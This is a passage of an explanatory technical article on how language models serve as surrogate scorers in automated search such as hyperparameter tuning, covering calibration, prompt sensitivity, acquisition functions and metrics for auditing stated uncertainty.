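# Calibration and prompt sensitivity of language models that score candidates in automated search

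## What a surrogate evaluator does in a search

Automated search methods look for a good solution among far more candidates than could be tested. A program proposes candidates, such as molecules, pieces of code, steps in a proof or settings for a machine-learning system. It tests a few and uses the results to decide what to test next. The test, or real evaluation, is the slow and expensive part. In materials research, one experiment can take days to weeks and cost hundreds to thousands of dollars, according to *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (Yu, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026).

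A surrogate evaluator is a model that predicts the result of a real evaluation using fewer resources, so that the search can reserve real evaluations for promising candidates. For decades the surrogate was nearly always a statistical model fitted to earlier results. Since about 2023, researchers have also tried using large language models (LLMs) as surrogates. The prompt describes the problem and lists earlier results, and the LLM outputs a score for a new candidate. Besides being inaccurate, these scores can be poorly calibrated, meaning that the uncertainty attached to them doesn't match the size of their errors. They can also be sensitive to the prompt, changing when only its wording, format or order changes.

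### The loop

Hyperparameter tuning makes a good running example. A hyperparameter is a setting that someone must fix before a machine-learning model starts training, such as the learning rate or the maximum depth of a decision tree. Nobody can read the quality of a configuration off the settings themselves. As Snoek, Larochelle and Adams (2012), in *Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms*, point out, each evaluation means running the whole training algorithm to completion. With a budget of 30 training runs, the search goes like this:

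1. Train with a handful of configurations, often random ones, and record the accuracy of each on held-out data. These pairs are the start of the history.
2. Propose a pool of new configurations, say 20.
3. Have the surrogate predict, from the history, how well each of the 20 would do.
4. Apply a selection rule to the predictions and pick one configuration, or a few.
5. Train with the pick and measure its accuracy.
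6. Add the result to the history and return to step 2, until the 30 runs are gone.

In *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, Frazier (2018) allows the search to end by returning either the tested candidate with the best result or the candidate with the highest predicted mean, tested or not. The second option relies heavily on the surrogate and is prone to the winner's curse, since the highest prediction tends to be an overestimate.

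The loop tests a surrogate's score only when that score is high or, under some rules, uncertain. If the surrogate scores an excellent configuration too low, the loop doesn't train it, so the history never contains the result that would correct the error.

A language model can also do other jobs in this loop. In *Agentic Calibration of Grey-Box Simulation Models* (Gómez-Guillén, Díaz and colleagues, 2026), it proposes the next candidate directly from the history, with no separate scoring step. Proposing and scoring are different skills, and success at one is weak evidence of ability at the other.

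### Three forms of prediction

*Large Language Models as Surrogate Models in Evolutionary Algorithms* (Hao, Zhang and Zhou, 2024) sorts surrogates by what they output. A regression surrogate predicts a value, such as 91.2% accuracy. A classification surrogate predicts a label, such as "good" or "bad". A relation surrogate takes two candidates and predicts which is better.

The three outputs carry different amounts of information. Values rank the candidates and also give the distances between them. Labels split the pool into two classes and leave the candidates within each class tied. Comparisons can be combined into a ranking but don't give distances, so they can show that one configuration beats another but not whether the gap is worth an hour of computing. LLM judges, which are language models prompted to grade or compare outputs, also use these three forms, although most work outside any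 search loop.

Hao and colleagues use the first two forms together in an evolutionary algorithm, a search that breeds new candidates from the better old ones. The prompt lists past candidates as rows of numbers with their results. For the classification task, it labels the top 30% of them as better and the rest as worse. The algorithm uses the predicted values to choose one new candidate for real evaluation, and the predicted labels to choose which untested candidates may help breed the next generation. Because those candidates are untested, a wrong label affects the search without being detected.

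Liu, Astorga and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models to Enhance Bayesian Optimization*, add uncertainty to the first two forms. Their prompt describes the machine-learning model and the dataset, then lists each past run as a line of text with its hyperparameters and accuracy. To predict a value, they ask the LLM the same question several times and take the mean and standard deviation of the answers. To predict a class, they ask for the probability that the result will beat a chosen threshold. Many selection rules use only the mean, $\mu$ (mu), and the standard deviation, $\sigma$ (sigma).

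### The Gaussian process, the usual comparison

Bayesian optimization keeps a probability distribution over each candidate's result and uses these distributions to choose which candidates to test. Its standard surrogate is the Gaussian process, which *Maximally Robust Satisficing Bayesian Optimization* (2026) describes as the most commonly used. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (Brochu, Cora and de Freitas, 2010) likens a Gaussian process to a function that returns the mean and variance of a normal distribution instead of a single number.

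The main assumption is that similar candidates give similar results. A formula called the kernel says how fast the similarity fades with distance. With the common squared exponential kernel and a single noise-free test, the arithmetic fits on one line. Let $d$ be the distance from the tested configuration to a new one, $f$ the tested result measured from the average, and $k = e^{-d^2/2}$. Then

$$\mu = k f, \qquad \sigma^2 = 1 - k^2,$$

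where 1 is the variance before any test. Suppose the tested configuration came out 4 points above average. At distance 0.5 the prediction is 3.5 points above average and $\sigma$ has shrunk to 47% of its starting value. At distance 2 the prediction is only half a point above average and $\sigma$ is back at 99%. More tests turn the same calculation into matrix algebra.

Once the kernel is fixed, $\sigma$ in this formula depends on where the tests lie but not on their results. It is zero at a tested point and grows with distance. An LLM need not behave this way. It can give widely scattered answers for a configuration whose result is already in its prompt, or nearly identical answers for one unlike anything in the history.

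The uncertainty of a Gaussian process is calibrated only as far as its kernel suits the problem, so Gómez-Guillén and colleagues are a bit generous in describing it as calibrated. Snoek and colleagues, for example, consider the squared exponential kernel unrealistically smooth for practical tuning. The Gaussian process is a comparison with a clear derivation, but that derivation doesn't guarantee calibration. LLMs attract interest as a substitute partly because they accept a problem described in words, and partly because they may bring knowledge from their training when the history has only five entries.

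### From prediction to choice

An acquisition function uses the surrogate's predictions to assign each candidate a value, which takes little compute, and the search tests the candidate with the highest value. Good acquisition functions balance testing the candidates that look best (exploitation) against testing candidates for which the surrogate's predictions are uncertain (exploration).

The upper confidence bound is the simplest:

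$$\mathrm{UCB} = \mu + \kappa\sigma.$$

The constant $\kappa$ (kappa), which the user sets, says how much a unit of uncertainty is worth. Expected improvement needs no such constant. Frazier derives it from a thought experiment in which one test remains and the search must return a tested candidate. If the best result so far is $f^*$ and the new test gives $f$, the gain is $f - f^*$ when that is positive and zero otherwise, since the old best is still available. Expected improvement is the average of this gain over the predicted distribution. For a bell curve, with the sign set for maximising,

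$$\mathrm{EI} = \sigma\,[z\,\Phi(z) + \varphi(z)], \qquad z = \frac{\mu - f^*}{\sigma},$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve at $z$ and $\Phi$ the area to the left of $z$. It rises with $\mu$ and also with $\sigma$.

Suppose the best accuracy so far is 90% and the surrogate scores two configurations. Configuration A resembles earlier runs, so its prediction has a small $\sigma$. Configuration B uses an unusual learning rate and has a lower predicted mean. A well-calibrated $\sigma$ for B would be 3 points, but an overconfident surrogate gives 1 point.

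| Candidate | $\mu$ | $\sigma$ | UCB with $\kappa = 2$ | EI (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90.5 | 0.5 | 91.5 | 0.54 |
| B, honest $\sigma$ | 89.0 | 3.0 | 95.0 | 0.76 |
| B, understated $\sigma$ | 89.0 | 1.0 | 91.0 | 0.08 |

Both rules select B for testing when its stated $\sigma$ is accurate, but select A when it is understated, even though the predicted means are unchanged. The upper confidence bound switches to A once B's stated $\sigma$ falls below 1.25 points, while expected improvement switches at about 2.4.

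If the surrogate understates every $\sigma$ by the same factor, a user of the upper confidence bound can multiply $\kappa$ by that factor and recover the choices that the correct $\sigma$ would have produced. Expected improvement has no parameter that allows this correction. No value of $\kappa$ helps when the surrogate is overconfident only about unfamiliar candidates, as in the table.

### Where a language model's uncertainty comes from

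An LLM writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a number called a logit for every possible next token. The program divides each logit by the sampling temperature $T$, raises $e$ to the result, and divides by the sum over all tokens to get probabilities that add up to one. It then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. Setting $T = 1$ leaves the logits unchanged. A lower temperature concentrates probability on the top token and a higher one spreads it more evenly, but the order of the tokens by probability stays the same.

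Measuring $\sigma$ by asking the model repeatedly gives a value that depends partly on the temperature the operator chose. Suppose the possible scores are 7, 8 and 9, each a single token, with logits 1, 2 and 0. At temperature 1 the probabilities are about 24%, 67% and 9%, and the standard deviation of the sampled scores is 0.56. For the same candidate and evidence, the standard deviation is 0.35 at temperature 0.5 and 0.69 at temperature 2. Nobody should therefore read the raw spread of repeated answers as an error bar before comparing it with real results.

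### Calibration, prompt sensitivity and ranking

A surrogate is calibrated when its stated uncertainty agrees with its observed errors: its 80% intervals contain the real accuracy about 80% of the time, and events to which it gives a 30% probability happen in about 30% of cases. The payoff for search is direct. *Online Calibrated and Conformal Prediction Improves Bayesian Optimization* (2021) uses the probability of improvement, the predicted chance that a candidate beats the best result so far. When the predicted distributions are calibrated, that number matches how often improvements occur. (In simulation research "calibration" has an unrelated meaning, fitting a simulator's parameters to observed data. Gómez-Guillén and colleagues use the word that way in their title.)

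Prompt sensitivity is a change in the score when the candidate and the evidence stay the same. Listing the past runs in a different order should not change a prediction, because the order carries no information about the new configuration. But LLMs process a prompt from left to right, and Liu and colleagues suspected that the order was making their uncertainty estimates worse. They now shuffle the past runs each time they repeat a question.

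Ranking accuracy is a separate property that measures only whether the surrogate puts candidates in the right order. A surrogate could order five configurations perfectly but attach an interval of ±0.1 points to each prediction and miss every real result by 2 points, so that none of its intervals contained the true result. Another surrogate could ignore the configuration and return the average and spread of accuracies across the whole pool for every candidate. Its intervals would contain the right share of results, so it would pass an overall calibration check, but every candidate would tie and the search would do no better than picking at random.

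Prompt sensitivity can also harm a search without changing the ranking. Suppose a rewording raises every predicted accuracy by 3 points. The ranking and every choice under the upper confidence bound stay the same. Expected improvement can still change the choice, because it compares the predictions with $f^*$, a measured result that the rewording does not affect. In the example above, with the calibrated $\sigma$ of 3 points, A's expected improvement becomes 3.5 points and B's about 2.5, so the search switches from B to A. A scorer that gives the same answer under every wording may also be wrong every time.

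### Which searches need the uncertainty

Any rule that tests the candidates with the highest predicted values needs only a ranking. The algorithm of Hao and colleagues sends the new candidate with the best predicted value to the real evaluation without using any $\sigma$. The common practice of generating many answers and keeping the top few also needs only a ranking. A relation surrogate is enough for such a search, and a scorer's stated confidence can be badly wrong without doing harm as long as the order is right. However, the selection rule does not explore, so variety has to come from the proposer. In an evolutionary algorithm, the breeding step supplies it. If the proposer also explores little, the search can settle early around a mediocre configuration.

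Upper confidence bound, expected improvement and Thompson sampling all need $\sigma$ for every candidate, in units that match the predicted values. Thompson sampling draws one plausible set of results from the surrogate and tests the candidate with the best result in that draw. Probability of improvement does not need a separate $\sigma$ if the surrogate directly supplies the chance of beating $f^*$, as the probabilistic classifier of Liu and colleagues can when the threshold equals the best result so far. That chance must still be accurate, and probability of improvement ignores the size of the improvement.

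A fixed cut-off, such as "train only configurations with a predicted accuracy above 90%", doesn't use stated uncertainty, but it depends on the scores' absolute values as well as their ranking. If a change of prompt lowers all scores by 3 points, the ranking stays the same, but the rule may reject the whole pool.

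## Choosing how to ask the model for a score

The selection rule determines whether the search needs a $\sigma$ or only a ranking, which settles part of the prompt's design. The builder still has to decide how much to tell the model about the problem, whether to ask for a number, a class or a comparison, and how to get a measure of uncertainty from the answer.

### What goes into the prompt

A typical scoring prompt describes the task, lists tested candidates with their results, presents the new candidate and fixes the format of the answer. Jawahar, Abdul-Mageed and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Performance Predictors are good initializers for Architecture Search*, used such a prompt to help a program look for good neural network designs. They asked GPT-4 how well a translation network with a given design would score after full training. The score was BLEU, which measures on a scale of 0 to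 100 how closely a machine translation matches a human one. The prompt had four parts:

1. A role, naming the task and the score to predict.
2. Five instructions, covering the dataset (with a few sample translations), the type of network, the efficiency figures in the examples, and how all of these might interact.
3. Definitions of the hyperparameters, such as the number of layers.
4. Ten example designs, each with its hyperparameters, an efficiency figure and its measured BLEU score.

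The usual predictor for this job was a supernet, a large trained network whose weights can be reused in smaller designs. Testing a small design with these weights gives the prediction, and is much quicker than training the design from scratch. Jawahar and colleagues compared the methods on 20 other designs for each of three translation datasets. Kendall's coefficient, in the table, is the share of pairs of designs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so 0.68 means about 84% of pairs were in the right order.

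| Predictor | Average error (BLEU) | Kendall's coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Best supernet | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4, full prompt | 0.29 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4, examples only | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Mistral 7B, full prompt | 0.75 | 0.25 |

GPT-4's average error was less than a third of the best supernet's, but its ranking was worse. Part of the difference in error arose because the supernets predicted too low a score for every design, whereas GPT-4 had ten measured scores in its prompt to set the scale. Adding a constant to the supernets' predictions would have reduced their error without changing their ranking. Mistral 7B, a small open model, had a lower average error than any supernet but put only about 62% of pairs in the right order. Choosing a scorer by its error would have meant picking Mistral 7B over the supernets, which would have made the search worse.

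Most of the gain in ranking came from the ten examples. Jawahar and colleagues credit two of the instructions with much of the rest, but the coefficient moved up and down by a few hundredths as they added instructions one at a time, and 20 designs per dataset are too few to conclude much from changes that small. Each prediction cost about one US cent at August 2023 prices, or $30 for the roughly 3,000 candidates in one search. To avoid paying that for every new search, they trained a small network to imitate GPT-4's predictions, and it did about as well as GPT-4. In their own search, the small network scored candidates for the first 15 of 30 rounds and a supernet scored them for the rest, which roughly halved the search time.

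GPT-4 and Mistral 7B are out of date, but later work also finds that the evidence in the prompt matters. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, asked models which of two machine-learning programs would score higher. Accuracy was 56.7% when the prompt contained only the task and the code, 59.0% when it also contained statistics about the data, and 61.3% when a language model had first turned those statistics into prose. A few rows of raw data added almost nothing to accuracy. Material about the wrong dataset also added almost nothing, so a longer prompt doesn't explain the gain.

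Another choice is how to write the numbers in the history. *Bayesian Optimization with Rich Auxiliary Information via LLMs* (2026) includes a prompt that lists past points in their original units, where one input runs from 4 to 35 and another from 100,000 to 3,500,000. Scaling every input to the same range gives shorter rows. If the prompt also omits the inputs' names and units, the model can't use prior knowledge of learning rates or tree depths.

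Long histories make every call more expensive. In a timing test by Hao and colleagues, 50 past candidates with five inputs each made a prompt of 3,000 to 4,000 tokens. Scoring the 20 configurations of the tuning example one at a time would send a history of that length 20 times, or about 70,000 tokens per round. Scoring all 20 in one query sends the history once, but one candidate's score can then affect another's.

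### Asking for a value or a class

The evolutionary algorithm of Hao and colleagues asks for both, with the same history, so it allows a direct comparison. It looks for the lowest value of a function and works as follows:

1. Test a starting population of $N$ candidates spread over the search space.
2. Breed $N$ new candidates from the tested population and from untested ones that the model labelled "better" in the previous round.
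3. Scale each input $z$ to the range from 0 to 1 with $\tilde z = (z - z_{\min})/(z_{\max} - z_{\min})$ and round it to three decimals. Scale the past results in the same way, but keep five decimals.
4. Write a prompt for each new candidate, with a task description, a procedure, the history, the candidate and the output format. The answer must be in JSON, a text format with named fields that a program can read.
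5. Ask for the candidate's value and convert the answer back to the original units. The prompt forbids the model to fit the function with code.
6. Ask in a separate prompt for the candidate's class, with "better" and "worse" in the history instead of values.
7. Run the real evaluation on the candidate with the lowest predicted value. Keep up to $N/2$ of the candidates labelled "better", untested, for the next round of breeding.

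The algorithm makes $2N$ model calls for every real evaluation. A variant that asks only for values makes half as many.

The scaling sets the best past result to 0, so the model must answer with a negative number to predict an improvement, and its prompt has no example of one. This does little harm here because the algorithm uses only the order of the values, but it could distort expected improvement.

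Hao and colleagues tested both questions with Meta's Llama3-8B and Mistral AI's Mixtral-8x7B on four standard mathematical functions. The history came from parents in a genetic algorithm, and the model had to pick the better half of their offspring. Precision $P$ is the share of picks that belong in the better half, recall $R$ is the share of the better half that the model picks, and $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$. Picking half the candidates at random gives about 0.5 on all three.

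| Model and question | F1, 5 inputs | F1, 10 inputs | Recall, 5 inputs | Recall, 10 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, value | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Llama3-8B, class | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Mixtral, value | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Mixtral, class | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

Llama3-8B did no better than chance when asked to classify candidates. Mixtral labelled almost none of them "better", so it would contribute hardly any candidates to the breeding step. Both models beat chance when asked to predict values instead, probably because classification requires the model to infer a boundary between classes from the labelled examples, while predicted values can be sorted without one.

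F1 tended to fall from the 2nd generation to the 22nd and 42nd. Hao and colleagues suggest that the population had converged by then and its candidates were unevenly spread. The decline is a problem because, late in a search, the scores have to separate good candidates from slightly better ones.

In full searches with 300 real evaluations, SACOSO, an algorithm with a conventional surrogate, had the best average rank among nine algorithms over eight problems, at 2.9. The values-only variant with Llama3-8B averaged 3.4 and Bayesian optimization 3.9, but which of these two did better depended on the problem. On the 10-input Ellipsoid function, a smooth bowl with its minimum at 0, Bayesian optimization reached 0.93 and the Llama variant only 24.4. On the bumpy 10-input Ackley function, the Llama variant did better, reaching 11.8 compared with 17.3 for Bayesian optimization.

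Those ranks also depend on how each algorithm generates candidates. A cleaner test used the same generator throughout. Each parent produced three trial candidates, and the model chose one. Choosing by predicted value beat random choice on all eight problems with both models, while choosing by class beat it on only three.

### Numbers from current models

Llama3-8B and Mixtral date from 2024 or earlier. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five current models to predict numerical scores outside any search loop. They collected 288 changes to machine-learning programs for eight past competition tasks. Half of the changes were meant to improve the score and half to worsen it. Each model predicted the new score from the task, the current code and its score, the idea behind the change and the code change itself. The prompt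 included no history of other experiments.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest $R^2$, 0.49, so its predictions and the real changes shared about half their variance. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 0.41 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 0.38. The open models scored lower, with 0.18 for GLM-5.3 and 0.13 for Kimi K3. Under a simple bell-curve model, a search that picks the idea with the highest prediction gets on average $\sqrt{R^2}$ of the gain it would get from the best idea, which is 70% for Opus 5.5 and 36% for Kimi K3. The models predicted the direction of a change correctly for 69% to 82% of the ideas.

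A model with a good average can still do poorly on a particular task. GPT-6 Astra's $R^2$ ranged from 0.81 on one task to 0.02 on another. Raising the reasoning level from lowest to highest took Opus 5.5 from 0.35 to 0.49 but barely changed the results of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, so with some models the extra reasoning adds cost for little benefit.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate the size of changes. They regressed each model's predictions on the real changes and found a slope of 0.61 for Opus 5.5. A search requires the reverse regression, which estimates the real change from the prediction. Its slope is $R^2$ divided by theirs, or $0.49/0.61 \approx 0.8$ for Opus 5.5. When Opus 5.5 predicts a gain of 10 units, the real gain is therefore about 8 on average, and for Kimi K3 it is about 6, so anyone acting on these predictions should shrink them.

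Some searches use one model both to propose candidates and to score them. In *Multi-Objective Hierarchical Optimization with Large Language Models* (2026), an LLM generates candidates in several regions and predicts values for the whole pool, and only a small batch goes on to the real evaluation. A model might favour its own proposals. Bansal and colleagues tested for this bias and found none, with an average difference of 0.01 standard deviations.

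### Asking for a comparison

A model can compare two candidates without a scale or a boundary. *LLM-Assisted Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (Han, Lee and Lee, 2026) cites earlier findings that language models judge pairs more consistently than they give absolute scores. The drawback is the number of pairs, which reaches 1,770 with 30 tested and 30 new candidates.

*Relation Reasoning with LLMs in Expensive Optimization* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the evolutionary algorithm above by some of the same authors, cuts this down by using tested candidates as anchors. Each prompt gives the model one anchor and the results of comparing it with the other 29 tested candidates. The model then predicts how the anchor compares with each of the 30 new candidates, so 30 prompts give 900 comparisons. A new candidate's score is the number of anchors it beats minus the number it loses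 to. These scores rank the candidates but don't show how uncertain the model is, because a middling candidate scores near zero even when the model is sure of every comparison.

General-purpose models did badly at this. Lu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and two Qwen models on the same four functions that Hao and colleagues had used. For most of the models, the correlation between the predicted and true rankings was near zero or negative. This is hard to reconcile with the success of the small Llama3-8B as a value predictor. Lu and colleagues also drew candidates from later generations, up to the 90th, and asked for 30 comparisons in a single answer, and both differences could matter. Nobody has separated their effects from the effect of asking a different question.

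Lu and colleagues then trained a small Qwen model specifically for such comparisons, and it ranked candidates better than all the general models. But its training data included runs on those same four functions, so the result is only weak evidence of how well it would rank candidates on new problems. A comparison of searches on 45 problem settings is more informative. The algorithm using the trained model did significantly better than Bayesian optimization on 23 settings and significantly worse on 20.

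Comparisons of real programs also give a weak ranking. The best model Zheng and colleagues tested, DeepSeek-V3.2, was right on 61.5% of 18,438 pairs, and GPT-5.1 was right on 58.8%. A ranking with 61.5% of its pairs in the right order has a Kendall coefficient of only 0.23. When the researchers asked for a ranking of a whole list at once, the top choice was the best in 31.1% of cases.

Han and colleagues changed the subject of the comparison. Engineers often have a cheap simulator that leaves out some of the physics, and an expert can describe in words what is missing. The LLM reads the description and judges which of two designs needs the larger upward correction to the cheap result. It may abstain. A statistical model turns these judgments into a smooth function $g(x)$, and the prediction for the expensive simulation is

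$$y(x) = a\,y_{\text{cheap}}(x) + b\,g(x) + \delta(x),$$

where real results determine the weights $a$ and $b$ and the remaining error $\delta$. If the judgments are consistently backwards, $b$ comes out negative and corrects them. If the model abstains every time, $g$ is zero and the method reduces to the ordinary one.

On a battery design problem, this cut the area under the regret curve by 61%. That area adds up how far the search is from the best design over time. The LLM makes all its comparisons before the search starts, so more rounds don't require more LLM calls. Han and colleagues also varied the model and the quality of the expert's description independently. The description accounted for about 93% of the variation in performance between conditions, and the choice of model for about 2%. This split depends on how much the four descriptions differed, and it comes from a single problem.

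### Three sources of uncertainty

Repeated sampling, which Liu and colleagues use to get $\sigma$, works with any service that returns text, provided the sampling temperature is above zero. However, ten answers for each of 20 configurations require 200 calls per round. The estimate is also rough when there are few samples. For bell-shaped answers, the relative error of a standard deviation from $k$ samples is about $1/\sqrt{2(k-1)}$, or 35% with five samples and 24% with ten. More seriously, the spread measures only how much the model's guesses differ from each other. If a model answers 91% ten times for a configuration that turns out to reach 84%, $\sigma$ is zero and gives the search no reason to explore.

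Using token probabilities takes only one call to the model. If the model gives the word "better" a probability of 0.6 and "worse" 0.2, with the rest on other tokens, the program divides 0.6 by the sum of the two and gets a 75% chance of "better". This requires access to the probabilities, which open models allow but many commercial services restrict or withhold. If the score is a single token, the program can also compute an expected score. But a value like 0.41148 usually takes several tokens, and the probability of the first digit doesn't show how likely the later ones are. The probabilities are also less informative when the model reasons before answering, because once it has written that configuration A is superior, it will give "A" a probability close to 1 whether or not the reasoning was sound.

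Asking the model to state its confidence takes the least extra compute, since it adds only a few tokens to an answer the search needs anyway, and it works with any model. Zheng and colleagues asked for a number between 0 and 1 with every comparison, and their agent relies on a prediction only when that number passes a threshold. They found that accuracy rose with stated confidence and describe the model as well calibrated. But a model can show that trend and still be badly overconfident, for example if it is right 65% of the time when it claims 95% and 55% of the time when it claims 70%. Its stated confidence can still separate more reliable predictions from less reliable ones, but a threshold of 0.9 doesn't mean that 90% of accepted predictions are right.

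*MLE-World* (2026) also uses confidence to decide when a real run is necessary. Its model predicts everything a program would print, including error messages and validation scores, so the search can repair a faulty candidate as well as reject it.

### Matching the question to the search

The call counts below assume 20 new candidates, 30 tested ones and a separate call for each candidate or anchor.

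| What to ask for | Calls per round | Access needed | Typical failure | Suitable search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One value | 20 | Text | Wrong scale or size of change | Testing the top few candidates |
| Ten sampled values | 200 | Text, temperature above zero | Spread too small when all guesses share an error | Upper confidence bound, expected improvement, Thompson sampling |
| A class in words | 20 | Text | Nearly all candidates get one label | Rough screening of a large pool, after a check that both labels occur |
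| A class with its token probability | 20 | Token probabilities | Probability near 1 after written reasoning | Probability of improvement, with the best result so far as the boundary |
| Comparison with tested anchors | 30 | Text | Weak overall ranking | Evolutionary selection, preferably with a model trained for the task |
| Comparison with stated confidence | 10 for 10 separate pairs | Text | Overconfidence | Choosing between a few programs, with real runs for doubtful pairs |
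| Comparison of a cheap simulator's errors | None after the start | Text | Poor expert description | Engineering design with a cheap and an expensive simulator |

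## Checking the stated uncertainty against real results

The model's answers are claims about results that nobody has measured yet, whichever question the builder chooses. Checking them requires real evaluations, which are in short supply during the search. For probabilities, the measures need only a confidence and a right-or-wrong label for each case. Even so, pipelines that use LLM judges commonly assume that the confidence is calibrated without checking, according to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026).

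### Running the audit

For the tuning example, an audit could go like this:

1. Fix the model version, the prompt, the sampling temperature and the number of answers per candidate. Changing any of them produces a different scorer.
2. Draw a few configurations at random from the pool that the search is about to score.
3. Record the surrogate's prediction and uncertainty for each one before training with it.
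4. Train with these configurations and compute the measures described below.
5. Compute the same measures for a Gaussian process fitted to the same history, and for a constant prediction that gives every configuration the average and spread of the history.
6. Add the results to the history, and repeat the check later with new configurations.

The random draw in step 2 matters because the configurations that the search picks are a biased sample. Each one also supplies a prediction and a result without extra testing, but the search picked it because its score was high. Through the winner's curse, its result can therefore fall short of the prediction even if the surrogate's intervals have the right coverage over the whole pool. Both records are worth keeping separately, since the random draw measures the surrogate's calibration over the pool and the search's picks show how large the errors are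 on the configurations it chooses to test.

If a search allows 30 runs, five random ones use a sixth of them. Testing the scorer on an old tuning job whose results are already on file requires no new runs. This can expose a bad scorer, but a good result may not carry over to the next job. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, fitted corrections to the confidence of 13 LLM judges on one kind of task and applied them to another. The study covered eight kinds of task, all outside any search. They looked for a way to predict when a correction would fail. The obvious candidate, the difference in accuracy between the two tasks, had a correlation of only 0.25 with failure (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.55). Good ranking on the new task doesn't show that a correction works either, because any correction that keeps the scores in the same order doesn't change the ranking,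 whether it makes the probabilities better or worse.

A model's uncertainty can also change within one search. In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) showed language models the points of an unknown function one at a time and tracked the probability the models gave their own answers. This confidence first fell and then recovered, while the uncertainty of a Gaussian process shrank steadily on the same points. When the least informative points came first, the models stayed confident for longer although they had learned little. A check after five results is therefore weak evidence about the scorer after 20. Lei and Cooper also argue that comparing predictions with results is not enough when data are scarce, since a confident guess can be right by luck, and they propose a separate measure called uncertainty alignment.

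### Measures for probabilities

Suppose the surrogate gives each configuration a probability $p_i$ of beating the best result so far, and $o_i$ is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the $N$ predictions into $M$ bins by stated probability and compares the average prediction in each bin with the share that came true:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\bar o_m - \bar p_m\bigr|,$$

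where $n_m$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$. For a judge that picks one of two answers, $p_i$ is its confidence in the pick and $o_i$ records whether the pick was right. An ECE of 0.10 means that stated and observed rates differ by 10 percentage points on average.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2.$$

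Suppose half of all configurations beat the best result so far. A surrogate that always answers 50% has an ECE of 0 and is useless for choosing between them. Now take a surrogate that says 90% for half of the configurations, of which 80% succeed, and 10% for the rest, of which 20% succeed. It is overconfident, with an ECE of 0.10, but far more useful. The Brier score puts the two in the sensible order, at 0.25 for the constant answer and 0.17 for the overconfident surrogate. If $q$ is the true success rate among candidates with the same stated $p$, the expected score splits into two parts:

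$$\mathrm{Brier} = \text{average of } (p-q)^2 + \text{average of } q(1-q).$$

The first part is miscalibration, and the second is the uncertainty left after sorting the candidates. For the overconfident surrogate they are 0.01 and 0.16, so nearly all of its score comes from the remaining uncertainty. A Brier score alone doesn't show whether a scorer is overconfident or faces a hard task.

In a small audit, even a perfectly calibrated scorer can have a high ECE by chance. With 20 predictions in four bins of five and a true success rate of 70% in every bin, its ECE would be about 0.17. ECE also doesn't show whether the scorer is overconfident or underconfident, so an auditor should report average confidence minus accuracy next to it. Afrin and Shihab, who had only 24 test cases per task, used the Brier score and the log loss as their main measures and ECE as a secondary one.

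The log loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability given to the outcome that occurred. Its penalty for confident errors has no upper limit. A wrong answer at 90% confidence has a loss of 2.3, one at 99% has a loss of 4.6, and one at 100% has an infinite loss unless the auditor caps the probabilities, so a single case can determine the score.

Papers can mean different things by calibration, so the definition is worth checking. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) uses the word for whether confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones. This measures ranking, so a model can do well on it even if the answers it gives 80% confidence aren't right 80% of the time.

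### Measures for numeric predictions

For a predicted accuracy with a mean and standard deviation, the basic quantity is the error in units of the stated uncertainty:

$$z_i = \frac{y_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i},$$

where $y_i$ is the real result. Coverage is the share of results within a chosen number of standard deviations, $k$:

$$C_k = \frac{\text{number of cases with } |z_i| \le k}{N}.$$

If the errors are normally distributed, a calibrated surrogate has a $C_1$ of about 68% and a $C_2$ of about 95%. Coverage doesn't measure how far a result falls outside the interval. It can also look correct overall when the intervals are too wide for familiar configurations and too narrow for unusual ones. Plotting $z$ against the distance from the nearest tested configuration helps to reveal this problem, which matters for search because exploration depends on the unusual configurations.

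Sharpness is the average width of the intervals, for example the mean of the $\sigma_i$. A smaller value is better only if coverage is right. The formula doesn't use the real results, so a surrogate can reach perfect sharpness by setting every $\sigma_i$ to zero.

The log predictive density (LPD) combines everything in one number. It is the average logarithm of the height of the predicted curve at the real result:

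$$\mathrm{LPD} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[-\ln\sigma_i - \tfrac{1}{2}z_i^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2\pi\right].$$

Higher scores are better in this form, though some papers flip the sign. The first term penalises wide intervals, and the second penalises errors that are large relative to the stated $\sigma$.

Because LPD measures accuracy as well as calibration, an overconfident surrogate can score higher than a calibrated one. Suppose surrogate A has typical errors of 1 point and a stated $\sigma$ of 0.7, while surrogate B has typical errors of 3 points and a stated $\sigma$ of 3. Only 52% of results fall within one $\sigma$ of A's predictions, but A's LPD is −1.58 and B's is −2.52. A's LPD would stay higher until its stated $\sigma$ fell to about 0.46, where its coverage would be 35%.

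### What five errors can prove

Suppose an audit of five random configurations gives $z$ values of 0.5, −2, 3, −1 and 2.5. Two of the five lie within one $\sigma$. Coverage is therefore 40% against an expected 68%, so the surrogate looks overconfident.

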